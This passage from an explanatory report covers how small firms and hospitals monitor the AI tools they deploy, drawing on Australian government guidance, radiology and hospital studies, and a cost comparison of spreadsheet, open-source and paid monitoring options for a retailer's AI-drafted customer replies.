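A firm that has to review every output saves much less time, since reading a draft takes four of the six minutes. If it handles few cases and errors would be serious, it may do better to work by hand and use the AI only for tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting a subject line.

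### What official guidance asks of small organizations

Australia has guidance for firms of this kind. The short version of the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) is for organizations in the early stages of using AI. It has six practices, each split into actions for getting started and next steps. The starting actions include monitoring a system after launch, giving people a way to challenge its decisions, and making sure that someone can pause it, reverse its actions or shut it down. The next steps include setting up a process for investigating incidents, naming a person responsible for each system, and keeping an alternative way to do the work. A shop that took only the starting actions might notice the old returns period but have no plan for the 79 customers. If a system writes to customers without review, the incident process should be in place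 from the first day.

The longer version, for governance and technical staff, recommends a documented response to "all foreseeable issues and harms". The National Artificial Intelligence Centre also recommends reporting near-misses and deciding beforehand what would justify ending a system's use and who would oversee this. Neither version gives a number of hours, an alarm level or a sample size, so a firm has to set these itself.

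Australian public agencies have stricter duties. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 39* requires them to give each incident a severity level, analyse its root cause and take corrective and preventive action. The Australian Government's monitoring criteria add two requirements that are also sensible for a shop: the people who operate a system must understand when, why and how to intervene, and agencies must track running costs.

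None of these documents reports whether organizations that follow them have fewer or shorter failures, so the guidance is better read as a list of things to arrange than as a tested method. For evidence on adoption, the National Artificial Intelligence Centre cites a 2025 survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance but only 29% had implemented the relevant practices. Confidence in responsible AI had declined at organizations with 20 to 99 employees.

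### What hospitals do with AI they buy

Hospitals and clinics are much larger than the retailer, but many also buy AI that they can't inspect and lack staff to check it. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe in 2024. Most of their AI projects were not yet fully live. The most common way to monitor the AI was to compare its results by hand with the radiologist's report afterwards, which closely resembles the retailer's audit. The radiologists lacked time for this, and colleagues didn't record errors consistently because it added to their work. They advised starting with a simple periodic comparison and improving it.

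*AI Monitoring*, from the American health care quality organization IHI, reports that most health systems rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. It recommends at least a fixed schedule, named measures, and thresholds that lead to a formal decision on whether to keep the tool. One of its examples is a model that predicted which heart patients would return to hospital. The model passed the usual test of accuracy, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk were false alarms. A committee found this by checking how often a flag was right, as the retailer does with its AI judge.

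*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that only 58.1% of a national sample of American hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous drift detection. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that local evaluation was more common in hospitals that had high profit margins, built their own models or belonged to a larger group. So small independent buyers seem to check their AI least.

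The benefit of monitoring remains largely unmeasured here too. *Beyond Time Saved* examined six studies of AI that writes doctors' notes. All six measured time saved or clinicians' satisfaction, but none compared performance across patients' languages or tested whether doctors accepted the AI's mistakes. A shop that judged its system by hours saved would have the same gap and might never notice problems with its Dutch drafts.

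### Spreadsheets, open-source tools and paid services

The retailer can do most of its monitoring in a spreadsheet. More elaborate tools mainly save handling time:

| Tool | What it can do for the retailer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Draw samples, calculate intervals, keep the control chart and the list of rulings | No extra fee; someone imports the log by hand |
| Open-source tool | Collect the log, rerun the reference set and draw charts automatically | No licence fee, but perhaps 16 hours of a programmer's time to set up, then regular updates |
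| Paid monitoring service | The same, usually with alerts and support | A subscription, plus the work of connecting it |

At the shop's wage of 45 euros an hour, 16 hours of setup cost 720 euros. A tool that saved one hour a month, after subtracting time spent on updates, would take 16 months to pay for itself, and a hired programmer would probably charge more. All the shop's monitoring apart from triggered review costs 270 euros a month, so a paid service that charges more than that can't pay for itself through saved time alone. To justify its price, it would also have to find errors earlier, and a person would still have to grade drafts.

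Access to an AI system's outputs can matter more than the price of monitoring. *Aival Monitor, Aival Analysis Lab*, a vendor's account published by the British government, describes a service that monitors hospitals' imaging AI and sends an alert when performance falls below a set threshold. Customers need no technical expertise, but the service has to receive the AI product's outputs. A retailer whose helpdesk program doesn't export its drafts couldn't use such a service.

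Buyers also have little independent evidence of how well these tools work. In Naveed and colleagues' review, 78 sources presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use. The shop can run its own small test during a free trial by loading the log from 1 September to 19 October, with personal details masked, and checking whether the tool would have flagged the 30-day replies before the customer did.
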